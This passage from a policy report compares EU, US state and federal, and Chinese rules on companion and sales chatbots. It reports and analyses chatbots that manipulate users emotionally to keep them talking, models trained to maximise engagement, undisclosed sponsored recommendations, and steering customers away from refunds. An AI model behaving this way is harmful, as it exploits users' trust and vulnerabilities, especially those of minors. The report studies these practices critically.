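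Her objection is persuasive for pleas to stay after a goodbye, because the user has already said what they want and shouldn't have to repeat it in a settings menu. It is weaker for features such as a personalised greeting, which many users may enjoy. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off until the user chose them, but the respondents are not a representative sample.

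Before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger argued in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that business models that depend on engagement predictably produce manipulative and addictive designs. An off switch leaves that incentive in place. If users turned off a chatbot's pleas to keep talking, a company that still rewarded it for long conversations might end up with a subtler tactic, such as the chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say.

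### Companions that minors can use

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would go further for services that minors can use. Its Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small or very small businesses, monitor those risks afterwards. Games and social networks that contain such a chatbot could not activate it automatically or encourage minors to use it.

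Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text of the EU Kids Act is narrower than her statement, because it targets dependency and does not ban a chatbot from comforting a child. Roeingh places a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves in the grey area between attachment and dependency. A single plea to stay might therefore be legal, but a companion that regularly tells a 12-year-old it needs them would be hard to defend.

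Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. This would prevent a companion chatbot from learning over several weeks which pleas work on a particular child. But Roeingh points out that a chatbot without access to the previous night's conversation could miss a warning sign, such as a child talking about suicide. The safety exception is meant to prevent this, but it requires the provider to keep some record of the conversations and decide which parts matter.

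Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training, although training can teach a chatbot to be agreeable or to keep users from leaving. A provider could formally comply by removing a plea from the chatbot's instructions while still training the model with rewards for getting users to reply. Testing before launch may also miss the problem. In the British trial of warm chatbots, sadness at parting built up over four weeks, so a one-afternoon test would have missed most of it.

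## What do the United States and China allow?

The coffeehouse pitch would be illegal in the United States as well as in Europe, because federal consumer law bans deceptive advertising whatever technology delivers it. A companion chatbot that begs an adult to stay is probably legal in most states, though several will ban such pleas to children in 2027. Since July 2026, China has required companion services to stop when a user of any age asks to leave.

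### Deceptive or unfair

The United States has no general federal law on AI. The main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a buyer lost money.

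The couple in the coffeehouse meet this test. A reasonable person would take them for real customers, and praise from real customers affects what people buy. The pitch would also break a more specific FTC rule, in force since October 2024, that bans testimonials from people who don't exist. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company knowingly breaks this rule.

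A labelled sales chatbot has much more freedom, and is certainly allowed to stop talking about the sound system. But if a buyer asks for a safe car and the chatbot recommends one without mentioning its mediocre crash ratings, the recommendation implies the car is safe, and the FTC could call the omission deceptive. Hidden sponsorship in a general assistant is an easier case. The travel assistants that Wu and colleagues tested often brought up a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsor. FTC guidance requires advertisers to disclose a payment that would change how much weight people give an endorsement.

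If a seller plays on a buyer's worry about looking poor but doesn't mislead him, the FTC would have to show that this is unfair. By statute, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Buying a suitable car at a normal price is not an injury. But small losses can count as substantial injury if many people suffer them, so the FTC might act against an airline whose chatbot steered thousands of passengers from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher.

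Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone does not normally make a practice unfair, so it would be hard for the agency to challenge a chatbot's plea that leaves an adult feeling guilty. The agency could argue instead that "I need you" is a false claim about the product, but it would have to show that the claim was likely to affect a user's choice, such as whether to keep paying.

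### Federal inquiries and a stalled Congress

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they check for harm, especially to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

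In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported subjects do not include sponsorship or engagement design, although questions about privacy could extend to what the companies do with people's conversations.

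The GUARD Act, a bill two senators introduced in October 2025, would keep minors off AI companions and make chatbots regularly disclose to users that they are not human. A year later, Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI", according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but many have ignored him.

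### Notices that the speaker is an AI

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Companies must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always give this notice and repeat it at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

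New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, even if no one would think otherwise, under a section of its business law, New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). Operators must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

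Utah has a weaker rule. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer clearly asks.

The California and New York companion laws exclude chatbots used only for customer service. They probably don't cover the coffeehouse couple, because the couple don't keep up a relationship with the listener. But since June 2026, another New York law has required advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers who look like real people. That description fits the couple almost exactly, though the penalty is only $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

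### Limits on keeping children talking

Several laws passed in 2026 also regulate how a chatbot behaves, but mainly towards minors. New York's governor signed one on 28 October that covers general chatbots as well as companions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features, including claims to have human emotions, emotional appeals and flattery. The message "Please don't leave, I need you!" involves at least the first two.

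The list also includes unprompted questions about a user's emotions. If a teenager said he felt better, a companion would not be allowed to respond by asking him to say more about his mood, as one did to the man in the earlier complaint. A chatbot also may not use personal matters that a minor mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, which would make it harder for the chatbot to learn which worries bring a particular child back.

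The ban on optimising engagement applies only when the optimisation overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company whose guardrails don't cover long conversations could comply without shortening any. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, limits how long children can use companion chatbots. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. From July 2027, the default limits will be one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with notifications off, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change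 these settings. The limits apply whatever tactics a chatbot has learned for prolonging conversations, so regulators don't have to identify those tactics first.

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Independent audits begin in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

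As written, SB 1119 seems to leave children in California with less protection for the first six months of 2027. It deletes the earlier law's special protections for minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin.

Laws in Oregon and Washington also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that both cover engagement optimisation and design. Washington's list of "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors includes feigning distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. Companies that break the Washington law may have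 to pay triple damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

Idaho and Nebraska had also passed chatbot laws by the spring, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, the chief policy analyst of the Virginia legislature's technology commission says that two state bills on companions and minors failed and that the commission was asked to study the subject.

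Adults may benefit indirectly from the rules for children. In New York, a company can offer the features banned for children only to users whose age it has checked. California lets a company skip age checks if it applies the main protections to everyone. A company that doesn't want to check ages would therefore have to stop its companion app from pleading with adults too. But neither law stops an app from pleading with adults who have proved their age.

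### Using the conversation to choose an advertisement

Under SB 1119, from July 2027, a companion app may not use personal information from a chat to target advertisements at a child. It may still show a labelled, age-appropriate advertisement based on an interest in goods that the child expressed in that session, as long as it does not build a profile. If a 17-year-old writes about how fast cars accelerate, the app may show him a car advertisement, but it may not use his remark that he is ashamed of his family's old car. Treating interests differently from other personal information is sensible, but a single sentence can reveal both an interest and a weakness.

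Utah has a stronger rule that also protects adults. Under HB 452, passed in 2025, a mental health chatbot may not use what someone types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. It may, however, use what they type to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. Of these state rules, this one comes closest to the ban on persuasive feedback loops that Rosenberg wants, but it does not cover a car seller's chatbot.

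Secretly measuring the man's pupils would break fewer rules in the United States than in Europe. No general federal privacy law requires a company to tell him about the measurements. Many states, including California, make larger companies disclose what personal data they collect, and Illinois requires written consent for scans of the iris or facial geometry. Elsewhere, the FTC would have to argue that hiding the sensors was deceptive.

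### Suing over engaging design

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young people, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

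The states rely on existing consumer-protection laws, so they don't have to wait for new chatbot rules. This approach has worked against social media companies. The suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a settlement does not establish that engaging design is illegal, and a chatbot's answers raise different questions from a feed of other people's posts.

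In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early case about AI companions, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with a companion on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge did not decide whether the design had caused the boy's death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

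### Is a plea protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. A law that bans chatbots from using flattery or emotional appeals restricts speech because of its content, and users may also have a right to hear that speech. A law meant to protect children can still violate the First Amendment. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

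Vague definitions make the objection stronger, because a company that can't tell what is illegal may block useful answers as well. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, warned that New York's bill would have a "chilling effect" on AI that benefits young people, and wanted it to cover only children under 13 so that teenagers kept access to information. Gluck told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil her essay is excellent may be flattering her or giving an honest opinion. New York's list covers both, since it also bans "personal opinions".

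Defenders reply that these laws regulate conduct or design, not speech. This argument is convincing for California's time limits and default notification settings, which apply whatever the chatbot says, and would also be convincing for a rule that a conversation must end when the user asks. It is much less convincing for New York's ban on opinions.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In the Garcia case, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that it was. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression, but did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A reward model that picks replies because they keep people talking resembles such an algorithm. The comparison isn't exact, because a company also trains its chatbot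 to follow guidelines on tone and values, and those may count as expression.

The free-speech objection is weak in the case of the coffeehouse pitch, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and courts generally let governments require plain factual disclosures in advertisements.

### China's rule on goodbyes

China's rules on human-like AI are final, despite the word "interim" in their title. The internet regulator and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

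Article 19 requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to exit by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to exit, the rule would prohibit replies such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" and the subtler "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". A company might argue that a casual goodbye is not a request to close the service, but the rule leaves it little reason to keep talking.

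Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights. Article 10 prohibits providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. An engagement objective is not illegal in itself, but a company that rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations would have to explain how this differs from encouraging dependence.

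Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI and give them a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

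The fines are small. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a problem, and can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order a service to stop, which would worry a large company far more. A provider must submit a safety assessment that includes how long people use the service, both before launch and again once the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

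These protections come with political censorship. The same Article 8 bans content that conflicts with "socialist core values" or incites people to overthrow the state. Providers must also watch for signs of crisis and notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger, which means monitoring very private conversations.

The rules exclude customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction, so they don't cover a car maker's ordinary chatbot. They would probably cover an avatar that befriended someone for weeks before recommending a car. The coffeehouse pitch would break other Chinese laws, which require advertisements to be recognisable as such and companies to tell people about the personal data they collect.

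### The main requirements compared

| Jurisdiction | AI identity | Sponsorship | Sensing | Engagement design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice unless obvious | Businesses must reveal their commercial purpose | Notice and a lawful basis | No specific ban for adults yet |
| US federal law | Only where hiding it would deceive | Disclosure where it would affect choices | No general duty to give notice | No specific rule |
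| California | Notice if companion users could be misled, and to all users known to be minors | Labels on advertisements to children in companion apps from July 2027 | Notice from larger companies | Time limits and other rules for children from July 2027 |
| New York | Regular notices from companions; disclosure of synthetic performers in advertisements | General rules against deceptive advertising | No specific rule in its chatbot laws | Ban on flattery and emotional appeals to minors from January 2027 |
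| China | Notice to all companion users | Advertisements must be recognisable | Notice, plus separate consent for sensitive data | Companions may not aim at addiction or obstruct an exit |
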